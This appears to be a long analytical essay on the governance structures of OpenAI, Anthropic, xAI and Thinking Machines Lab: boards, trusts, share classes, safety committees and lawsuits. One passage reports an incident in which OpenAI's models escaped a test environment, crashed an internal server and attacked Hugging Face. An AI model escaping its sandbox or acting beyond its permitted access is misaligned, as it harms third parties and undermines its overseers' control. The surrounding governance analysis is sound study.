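The Foundation supervises the PBC, but after the restructuring all eight of the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI says this overlap avoids fragmented governance and keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together.

It also means that the same people owe a duty to humanity as nonprofit directors and a different duty, partly to shareholders, as PBC directors. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on the difference. Not For Private Gain argues that even conscientious directors would struggle, and that the power to dismiss PBC directors means little if the directors would have to dismiss themselves.

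In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, its second director who does not also sit on the PBC's board. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The Foundation announced that he would join the safety committee and attend the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

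The appointment brought the number of Foundation directors who are not on the PBC's board to two out of eleven, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the restructuring published in October 2026, accepts that this met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. California's text is slightly awkward for OpenAI. It promises that "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit) will serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI's page says that a second director will "transition" to doing so. That suggests an existing director would leave the PBC's board, but OpenAI recruited a new one instead, so nine people still sit on both boards. Delaware's condition requires only two directors who are not on the PBC's board, and OpenAI plainly meets it.

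Christiano is nonetheless a more significant choice than his one vote on a board of eleven suggests, because he makes up a larger share of the committee that can stop a release. He has long taken the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, and he knows the technical work that the committee reviews. The Foundation says it wants directors who will challenge prevailing assumptions.

The report card is more critical of OpenAI's conflicts of interest. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion.

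None of this breaks the memorandum by itself. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, and the PBC's board may judge that the others' business ties don't compromise their independence. But the independence test is weak if the directors apply it to each other.

### Has the Foundation used its power?

The best evidence that the safety committee is more than a formality comes from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a release to be delayed, its requests for more information had delayed others, and the company had not resisted. OpenAI hasn't said which models these were or what worried the committee, so outsiders can't tell whether it prevented serious harm or just asked for extra paperwork.

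Two months later OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) compiled a timeline from OpenAI's technical report and other sources. OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

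Not For Private Gain thinks the incident may show that the PBC broke the mission-only rule, but the evidence doesn't support that. The rule limits what directors may consider, and the decisions here seem to have been made by staff, who may have misjudged the danger without thinking about profit. A better test would be whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings, because it cannot approve or refuse what it doesn't hear about. That is not publicly known. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the company's investigation, and according to the report card, California's attorney general is also investigating.

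The committee consists of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had staff to help them supervise the PBC, and in September 2026 the Foundation still had no chief executive. It had hired people for its grants programme, which planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. At the trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This was an odd way to describe the body that is supposed to be in charge, though he was answering a question about safety research and may not have meant to dismiss the committee.

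In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general. It counted five as met and presumed that eight more were, because nothing suggested otherwise. It called the mission-only rule and the commitments on the Foundation's resources and the independence of the PBC's directors potentially broken. It judged one commitment partly met and one uncertain, and left two open, the second separate director and the annual report. These critics had every reason to look for a clear breach and did not find one, though they could not see the contracts or any meeting minutes.

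OpenAI could settle some of this in its first annual report. It had not published one by September 2026, a month before the first anniversary of the restructuring.

### The word "safely"

Critics also accuse OpenAI of taking safety out of its mission. Fortune (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings. In the earliest, the goal was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In later ones, it was for AI to "safely" benefit humanity. The most recent omits both the financial clause and the word "safely", leaving only the goal that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University argues that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it.

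The change is less abrupt than it sounds. OpenAI has used the shorter wording in its Charter since 2018, and the attorneys general required the PBC to adopt the same mission as the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of the restructuring, says the mission has not changed since. The mission-only rule also explicitly mentions safety and security.

Ebrahim still has a point about how the rule works. Directors must judge safety questions by the mission alone, so the content of the mission matters more at OpenAI than at an ordinary PBC. "Benefits all of humanity" leaves them a good deal of discretion. If the mission said "safely", an attorney general would have a stronger case that a reckless release had violated it.

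In April 2026, Altman published new principles, which Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as more political than the Charter and more concerned with the present than with a future AGI. The Charter, including its promise to stop competing, was still on OpenAI's website in September, but the company has given little sign of how it would keep that promise.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI after a struggle over control and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He asked the court to remove Altman from the board and award damages to OpenAI's charitable arm.

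Musk was suing as a donor, not a shareholder, so the PBC statute played no part in his claims. He had also asked California for permission to sue in the state's name, but its Department of Justice refused. OpenAI notified the federal court of the refusal in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk told the jury that it was "not OK to steal a charity". OpenAI argued that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he could not control it. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims.

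The Decoder (2026) reports that the jury answered only the questions about the time limit. No court has therefore decided whether donors' gifts created a charitable trust, or whether the 2019 subsidiary or the PBC violated one. Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. According to Fortune (2026), the judge thought Musk would struggle on appeal because the timing was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer.

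The lawsuit was useful mainly for informing the public, who would not otherwise have heard Kolter discuss the delayed releases or known that Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. An appeal could revive the case, but for now only the attorneys general are in a good position to raise the underlying question. They have already agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided that what OpenAI told them was accurate.

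Some campaigners want them to go further. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition, which has more than 60 member groups in California according to Economic Security Project, wants an independent charity to control the nonprofit's assets. Bonta's office has confirmed to the coalition that it has an open investigation into OpenAI. A separate inquiry by 42 state attorneys general covers user safety, data and children (Stan (2026), *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*), issues that would apply to any company with a popular chatbot.

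### The stock market filing

On 8 June 2026, three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported. A confidential filing lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review a draft prospectus before the public sees it.

OpenAI first aimed to go public in the second half of 2026, then leaned towards 2027. The Decoder, citing *The New York Times*, attributes the delay to volatile markets and Altman's wish for a $1 trillion valuation. Altman told employees that he expected a listing within the next year and that the filing kept the company's options open. He also said progress on self-improving AI might be a good reason to stay private longer. OpenAI was still private in September 2026.

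A listing would put more pressure on the Foundation. Public shareholders would own shares in a company whose controlling charity can put its mission ahead of the share price, and the coalition has asked the SEC to make OpenAI explain that risk. Suing would also become much easier for shareholders, because the stake needed to enforce the balancing duty would fall from about $17 billion (at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation) to $2 million.

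New shares also dilute the Foundation. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, which is about 23% of $852 billion, so the stake has probably already fallen from the earlier 26%. Dilution doesn't affect the Class N rights, and OpenAI cannot weaken them without the Foundation's consent and 21 days' notice to California. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers, and the safety committee's contractual right to approve the PBC's actions, will remain in place after the listing.

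## How does Anthropic combine a public benefit corporation, a trust and founder control?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public before OpenAI, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Buyers got a stake in a Delaware public benefit corporation, as Inflection's investors had, but very little say in running it. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of the directors. On almost everything else, seven of the co-founders can outvote all the other shareholders combined through one special share they own.

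Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and built this structure in stages. The trust took its present form in 2023, and the founders' share was added when the company listed. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when the company's mission conflicts with its commercial interests. Investors clearly can't, but it is harder to say whether the trust can, because the founders and employees can overrule it together.

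### The purpose in the charter

Anthropic's charter states its public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for the long-term good of humanity. The company repeats this on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public.

This gives directors stronger grounds for caution than Inflection's promise of well-being and productivity. A board that wants to delay a dangerous model can cite the word "responsible", which has no counterpart in OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity. But the clause also makes building advanced AI part of the purpose, so a director who concluded that nobody should build such systems could cite it to justify slowing down, but not easily to justify stopping.

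### Why the founders added a trust

In 2021 Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its Series A, an early funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers and academics look for flaws in the plan. The result was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which received its powers when the Series C round closed in 2023.

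Anthropic gave its reasons in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the post that announced the details. Its argument rests on externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal for people who took no part in it. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's terms can bargain or go elsewhere, but someone harmed by a weapon that the customer built with Claude had no say in the deal. Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to serve the public less well as externalities grow, and it thinks those of AI may be larger than any before.

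Anthropic wrote that PBC status legally allows its board to weigh the public interest but gives directors no incentive to do so, because they are often paid in shares and still answer only to the stockholders who elect them. Anthropic's founders therefore tried to settle who chooses the directors, a question Suleyman's 2023 argument had left open.

Anthropic's solution was to give a trust Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove directors but pays it nothing. Legally it is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries, and its aim is the same as the company's. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic responsibly balance profit, the interests of the people it affects and its public benefit.

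Anthropic did not expect the trustees to interfere in ordinary business. It argued that commercial success usually helps the mission, because safety research needs frontier models and frontier models need revenue. The trust was meant for extreme events. For example, it could ensure that the company's leaders had reason to check a new model for catastrophic risks, or to protect it from foreign governments, before trying to be first to market.

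The arrangement resembles the plan for DeepMind, but Anthropic kept its shareholders, which made it far easier to finance.

### From one seat to four

Anthropic designed the trust to start weak. The number of directors it could elect would grow as time passed and the company raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. The trust started this way because the company wanted a chance to correct an untested structure. Anthropic also thought that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that checks matter more as its effects on society grow.

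*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong discussion of an earlier charter, quotes the final date for this phase-in as 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, if that came sooner. One participant, using figures from November 2024, thought the company had passed $6 billion and that the trust probably had its majority already, but the trust did not have a majority. The Information had reported earlier that the trust controlled one of five seats.

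The trust got its majority on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic then announced that trust-appointed directors made up most of the board, according to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston. The appointment came a year before the last possible date, but it may still have been late. If the board recorded the $6 billion in November 2024, the trust would have been due its majority in July 2025. Anthropic has not said when the board recorded it.

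The majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post based on the charter. That left Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, as the trust's directors.

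This explains why reports of the trust's strength differ. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, works from the final prospectus and writes that the trust elects four of the seven directors. Four is the number of seats the trust may fill, but loops counted only three people in them. By that count, the board had three directors elected by the trust and three others, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. As long as the fourth seat is empty, the trust cannot outvote the management.

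The trust was also short of trustees. In August, Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that only three of its five seats were filled. The criticism that the trust was slow to fill seats is therefore fair. The timing made the vacancies worse, because the trust is meant to check the company's leaders, who were then preparing to give themselves extra votes.

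### Five classes of stock

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A. The table draws on the S-1 and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The "general vote" covers all matters put to shareholders as a body, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Votes | Claim on profits | Holders |
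|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes | Public investors, the co-founders and others |
| E | Only on certain limited matters | No | Employees other than the co-founders |
| F (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No | A company that seven co-founders own, the Founder LLC |
| N | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund |
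| T (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board; no general vote | No | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |

Class N stock means different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Class N lets the OpenAI Foundation appoint the whole board, while Anthropic's has no votes. Anthropic's Class T has a role similar to OpenAI's Class N.

Class N shares become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a partner that sells its stake gives the buyer a vote. Zinner reports that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google 13.4%, not counting extra shares that the banks could sell. Google once refused to fund DeepMind without owning it. Five years after the DeepMind talks ended, it holds a large stake in Anthropic, a rival lab, with no vote on the board. Google never owned Anthropic, so it had no control to give up, and it gets a share of the profits.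 Non-voting stock probably also suits Google because competition authorities already watch it closely.

### The founders' share

The seven co-founders who belong to the Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei (his sister and Anthropic's president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, though Anthropic still considers him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

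Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that the Public Benefit Fund has 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company. By those figures, the seven together own roughly 10% of Anthropic. Their Class F share raises their part of the general vote to 50.1%, and new stock cannot dilute it. They also vote their Class A shares, so their actual majority is larger than 50.1%.

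Founder control is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg. Usually the founders' shares carry extra votes, so founders who sell most of their stock lose influence. Anthropic's founders could give away 98% of their shares and still control the vote. The reason is that each of them has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and under the usual arrangement they would lose influence by keeping that promise.

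The founders vote the share as a group, by majority. While all seven remain, four of them can direct it. If no majority agrees, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders.

Class F lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class A holders would then control the whole general vote, but the trust would keep its majority of the board because Class T has no expiry date. Until Class F lapses, if only three founders remained, two of them would be a majority and could direct 50.1% of the vote.

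### Who wins a contested vote

The founders' 50.1% and the trust's four seats are different powers, and adding them up as if they were parts of one vote gives the wrong answer. This is how the main decisions divide, assuming that the charter does not demand larger votes than Delaware's ordinary rules:

| Decision | Whose agreement it takes |
|---|---|
| Shareholder proposals, and three board seats | Most of the founders |
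| Four board seats | The trust, plus a further approval for one of them |
| Delaying a model, or replacing the chief executive | A majority of the board |
| Selling the company, or dropping PBC status | A majority of the board, then the founders |
| Overruling the trust | The founders and the employees |

If investors wanted Anthropic to release its models faster, their proposal would fail even if every Class A shareholder other than the founders voted for it. Anthropic warned buyers in its S-1 that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust and the Founder LLC together elect all seven directors, so these investors cannot elect a sympathetic one either. In 2023 Anthropic had created a board seat for its Series C and later investors to give them a voice "into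 the future". The listing ended that arrangement, and the founders now control the vote for the three seats that the trust does not fill.

In the case of the six-month safety delay that costs $1 billion in sales, Anthropic's directors, unlike OpenAI's, must weigh the loss against the public benefit. Anthropic's trustees, unlike OpenAI's safety committee, cannot order a delay because, according to the S-1, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. But they could appoint directors who favor one. Once all four of the trust's directors were in place, they could outvote the other three and dismiss the chief executive if he refused to carry out the decision. The founders could not remove these four by a general vote, because only the trust can elect and remove its directors.

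However, Zinner notes that filling one of the trust's four seats also requires someone else's approval. The trust can therefore fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. A *Wall Street Journal* report, which appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but Anthropic's 2023 post mentions only notice. After receiving notice, the trust can press its directors to vote against the plan, which has much the same effect as blocking it if they hold a majority and are willing to act.

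The board would have to approve a sale of Anthropic and the founders would then have to vote for it, so a buyer would need to persuade both. Dropping PBC status would require the same two steps, so the founders could not abandon Anthropic's public benefit alone while a trust-appointed board majority opposed it. This is much better protection than Inflection had, though it would not stop a buyer that only wanted the staff.

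Ordinary shareholders gained one thing from the listing, a much lower threshold for suing Anthropic over neglect of the balancing duty. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion, so a suit would have required about $28 billion of stock if the company were still private. It now requires $2 million, or about 24,000 shares.

### Overruling the trust

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was rare to get a structure like this right on the first try. It therefore included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. The company did not publish the percentages.

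Early critics focused mainly on the power that a supermajority of stockholders had over the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The concern was reasonable, because the trust was supposed to restrain the same investors who could assemble a supermajority. It lasted until the listing. In June 2026, when Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but identified the investors' power to terminate the trust as a key difference.

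The listing changed who can override the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The employees' Class E stock, which votes only on limited matters, appears to exist partly to make this possible. Outside investors can no longer win any general vote that the founders oppose.

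Whether this is an improvement depends on where the threat comes from. If Amazon, Google and the public shareholders wanted to remove a cautious trust, they would now need the founders' support, and the founders have more reason to resist than a typical investor. If the founders themselves were the problem, the trust would be weaker than it looks from its four seats, and it would need the staff to take its side.

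The only close precedent is discouraging, since OpenAI's staff helped force Altman's return in 2023 without a formal vote. Anthropic's employees do have a formal vote, and they also own stock, so they will be able to see from its daily price what a safety delay is costing them. But many of them joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and founders who turned reckless could not count on their votes. Requiring the employees' consent does limit the founders, but the limit is weakest in the case that worries people most, a dispute between outsiders who want to stop and a trusted founder who doesn't.

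### The trustees

The trust's first five members were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures; and Paul Christiano. Anthropic's board picked them after a year-long search. Trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the board, and serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit.

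Only Shah remains. Christiano has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The other trustees at the time of the listing were Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had left by the end of August, after Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment in January.

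Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' backgrounds support his view. Anthropic describes them as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four made a career in AI safety research. The directors they or their predecessors chose are mostly senior business executives. These backgrounds matter more than they would at OpenAI, where a specialist committee reviews releases, because Anthropic's trustees influence safety mainly by choosing directors.

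Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) makes a different objection from the left, arguing that Fontaine's place on the trust gave the national security establishment a say in the company without having to buy it. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security. Anthropic listed national security among the trustees' fields in 2023, so neither appointment is a secret or a change of policy, and one trustee in four cannot choose a director alone. Still, the criticism exposes a weakness of a self-selecting body, because the public is supposed to benefit from the trustees' choices but cannot replace the trustees.

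### What the filings answered

Before the listing, outsiders had to reconstruct the trust's powers from a blog post, an article by its lawyers and the charter on file in Delaware. The lawyers' article, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), described the design as a PBC fine-tuned with a special class of shares. loops found no provision in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required its consent. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. An unpublished voting agreement might also have bound the trust's choice of directors.

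On 22 October 2026 the *Journal* still described the trust as opaque. Anthropic published its S-1 four days later, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counted 33 exhibits attached to it. Anyone can now read who elects which directors, how trustees are chosen, when the founders' share lapses and who can overrule the trust. The last point addresses the oldest criticism, but not as critics had hoped, because it confirms that the trust does not have the final word. Checking the override in detail still requires the trust agreement, because the charter that loops examined did not contain it.

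### The argument over founder control

Anthropic justifies the Founder LLC in its S-1 by describing the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report on an early copy, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). People familiar with the plan told Weinberg and Pau that the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. Anthropic's leaders had never had such votes, and the company had to ask existing shareholders to approve them, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

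There is a good case for this. Unlike a private company, a listed one cannot choose its investors. With about 10% of the stock and no special share, the founders could have lost the three general seats to an activist fund that cared only about the next quarter's results. Three hostile directors would not be a majority, but they could have deadlocked the board while a trust seat was empty. The founders also know the technology, and their pledges to give away most of their stock give them less financial reason to cut corners.

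But the founders are the people whose decisions the trust exists to check. In its 2023 post, Anthropic argued that a company needs more checks as it grows and its effects on society deepen. The founders received majority control of the general vote when Anthropic was larger, and its models more dangerous, than ever before. Anthropic can reply that the new votes protect the company from a new kind of shareholder and take no board seat from the trust. That is true, but the votes also give the founders half of what they need to use the override and remove the check on themselves.

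Popular AI also argues that control by a small group may protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, but keeps that group's judgments on safety, access and acceptable use in place for years, whatever shareholders or customers think of them. The structure works very well if the founders' judgment is good, but if it is bad, the remedy is a trust that they and their staff can overrule.

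Anthropic put less emphasis on how it differs from other companies when it addressed investors. It did warn them that its decisions may not favor short-term results, and it states on the S-1 cover that directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. Mowshowitz still thinks the company played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound as normal as possible. Lawyers write prospectuses cautiously, so this is weak evidence of what the founders would do. But a future shareholder who objects to an expensive delay will quote the prospectus, and Anthropic would have been safer with blunter language.

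### The Public Benefit Fund

A week before it published its S-1, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, to donate to nonprofits or support the company's mission in other ways. The fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. It is one of the largest pools of money ever set aside for public purposes, though the OpenAI Foundation's stake is much larger.

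The fund's shares are Class N, so the people who decide what it gives away gain no influence over Anthropic's board. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, both owns a fortune and appoints OpenAI's directors. Anthropic's separation of grant-making from choosing directors has an advantage, because trustees who spend their time on grants may neglect supervision, as critics say has happened at the OpenAI Foundation. But the fund also gives its beneficiaries a stake in a high share price, and although it spreads the wealth from AI more widely, it does nothing to make Anthropic's AI safer.

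### Suppliers without votes

The listing raised about $107 billion, or nearly $120 billion with the banks' extra shares. The total included a private sale of $26 billion in Class N stock to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Investors will evidently pay for a share of the profits even if they get almost no control. OpenAI's investors had wanted conventional shares, and Anthropic's experience suggests that an uncapped return mattered more to them than a vote.

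Five of the seven private buyers already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, and their contracts give them rights that their shares don't. The contracts set when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which chip deliveries unlock payments and what happens if it misses rent. Rijo reported in October that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner stresses that there is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to pressure the company.

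They could still matter in a crisis. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The money from the listing comfortably covers that first year. After that, a long safety delay would cut the revenue that pays the suppliers, and neither the trust's directors nor the founders, with 50.1% of the votes, could cancel the bills.

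## What have xAI, Thinking Machines Lab and other AI companies done with the form?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, a nonprofit or a trust has a say over who sits on the board. Elon Musk's xAI and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab adopted a public benefit form without any such body. xAI had given up the status by May 2024, but the press did not report the change until more than a year later. Thinking Machines Lab appears to have kept it, and Murati can reportedly outvote the rest of the board.

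### xAI in Nevada

Elon Musk's xAI incorporated in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from the state's business portal. Nevada's version of the PBC is called a "benefit corporation", and before the end of the year The Information reported a filing from late November 2023 listing xAI as one. xAI may have had the status from the start or added it in November. The printout, from April, doesn't settle this, because it lists the company under Nevada's general corporation law, which also covers benefit corporations.

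Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups 'Benefiting Humanity'* gives xAI's purpose from the filing as a "material positive impact on society and the environment". This closely matches Nevada's definition of "general public benefit", a purpose that every benefit corporation in the state has automatically. xAI could have added a specific benefit, such as AI safety, and told its directors to give it priority, but neither outlet mentions one.

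Nevada's rules, in the Nevada Legislature's *Benefit Corporations*, are stricter than Delaware's on most points:

| | Delaware PBC | Nevada benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One or more specific benefits, which the founders write | A general benefit to society and the environment; specific ones are optional |
| Directors' duty | Balance three interests | Consider seven factors, including employees, customers and the environment |
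| Report | To shareholders every two years; may stay private | To shareholders every year, using an independent standard, and on the company's website |
| Who may sue | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million in stock if that is less and the company is listed | Holders of 2% of any class, any director, owners of 5% of a parent company, and anyone the charter or bylaws name |
| Vote to drop the status | Majority of the voting stock | Two-thirds of every class, voting or not |

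In Nevada a single director who thinks the rest of the board is neglecting the public benefit can go to court. Gizmodo concluded that no outsider could hold xAI to its promise, which was true unless xAI's charter or bylaws named an outsider who could sue. Neither the company nor its directors owe damages for failing to create the benefit, so a successful plaintiff could get only a court order and perhaps legal costs.

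### How xAI dropped the status

CNBC reported in August 2025, citing Nevada records, that xAI had ended its status as a public benefit corporation by 9 May 2024. The status lasted fourteen months at most, and less than six if xAI adopted it in November 2023.

A Nevada company gives up benefit corporation status by deleting the sentence in its charter that calls it a benefit corporation. Holders of two-thirds of every class of shares must approve, including classes that normally have no vote. Delaware also required a two-thirds vote until 2020, but now requires only a simple majority of the voting stock. *AI Governance*, an essay from the venture capital fund Variant, cites the simple majority as one reason PBC status alone does not bind a company. The criticism is fair, but xAI gave up its status under Nevada's stricter rule.

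xAI's vote count is not public. Gizmodo, citing The Information, wrote that investors in X, Musk's social network, would own 25% of xAI. If they held a class of their own, just over a third of that class could have kept the status in place. A rule like Nevada's gives every group of investors a veto, but investors seldom have a reason to use it to protect a purpose that might cost them money.

Nevada's benefit corporation chapter does not require a company to tell the public that it has given up the status. The amended charter goes into the state's files, where anyone who looks can find it. Journalists reported xAI's adoption of the status within about a month, but its exit only after about fifteen months. In 2023 Gizmodo described the benefit structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as a bet that trust would decide which AI products people choose. On that view, xAI kept the advantage of the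 status for more than a year after giving it up. There is no evidence that it hid the change, and it may not have thought it worth announcing.

The annual report might have alerted people sooner. Nevada normally requires it within 120 days of the end of the financial year. If xAI's year ended in December, its first report was due by the end of April 2024. The company therefore gave up benefit corporation status at about the time it would have had to publish one, though that could be a coincidence.

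xAI merged with X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over the combined business on 2 February 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion* cites Nevada records that list SpaceX as the "managing member" of X.AI Holdings. Managing members run limited liability companies, which cannot be benefit corporations under Nevada's chapter. In its prospectus, SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), SpaceX describes itself as a Texas corporation.

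If xAI had kept its benefit status, that probably would not have stopped the SpaceX deal. A merger that ends the status needs approval from two-thirds of every class of shares, and shareholders who like the price will usually approve the merger and the loss of status together.

Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that, at the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk told the company's lawyer that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had the same problem. He said he objected to turning a nonprofit into a for-profit company, not to for-profit AI itself. That position is consistent, but he had given up xAI's status as a public benefit corporation, one of the few legal forms meant to reduce the risk he acknowledged.

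### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer before she launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. eWeek reported that she had structured it as a public benefit corporation and hired about 30 researchers and engineers. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* reports that 20 of them came from OpenAI and lists five co-founders besides Murati: John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz.

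At its launch, Thinking Machines Lab said it wanted to make AI more accessible, understandable and customizable. By July 2026, its mission, as stated in *Inkling* (2026), was to build AI that "extends human will and judgment". The benefit clause in its charter may differ from these public statements.

Inkling is the company's first open-weights model, so anyone can download and adapt it. This fits the mission well, but the company cannot recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. A promise to make AI customizable would also give little support to a director who wanted to hold back a later model. Suleyman, by contrast, thought the main danger was the spread of powerful models to large numbers of people. The law lets the founders of a public benefit corporation adopt either view as its purpose.

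Fortune (2025), following The Information, reported that one Thinking Machines Lab founder could win every board vote and that the founding team's shares would carry 100 times the votes of ordinary shares. The company declined to comment. The *Thinking Machines Lab* page on Kris Yotam's wiki identifies that founder as Murati.

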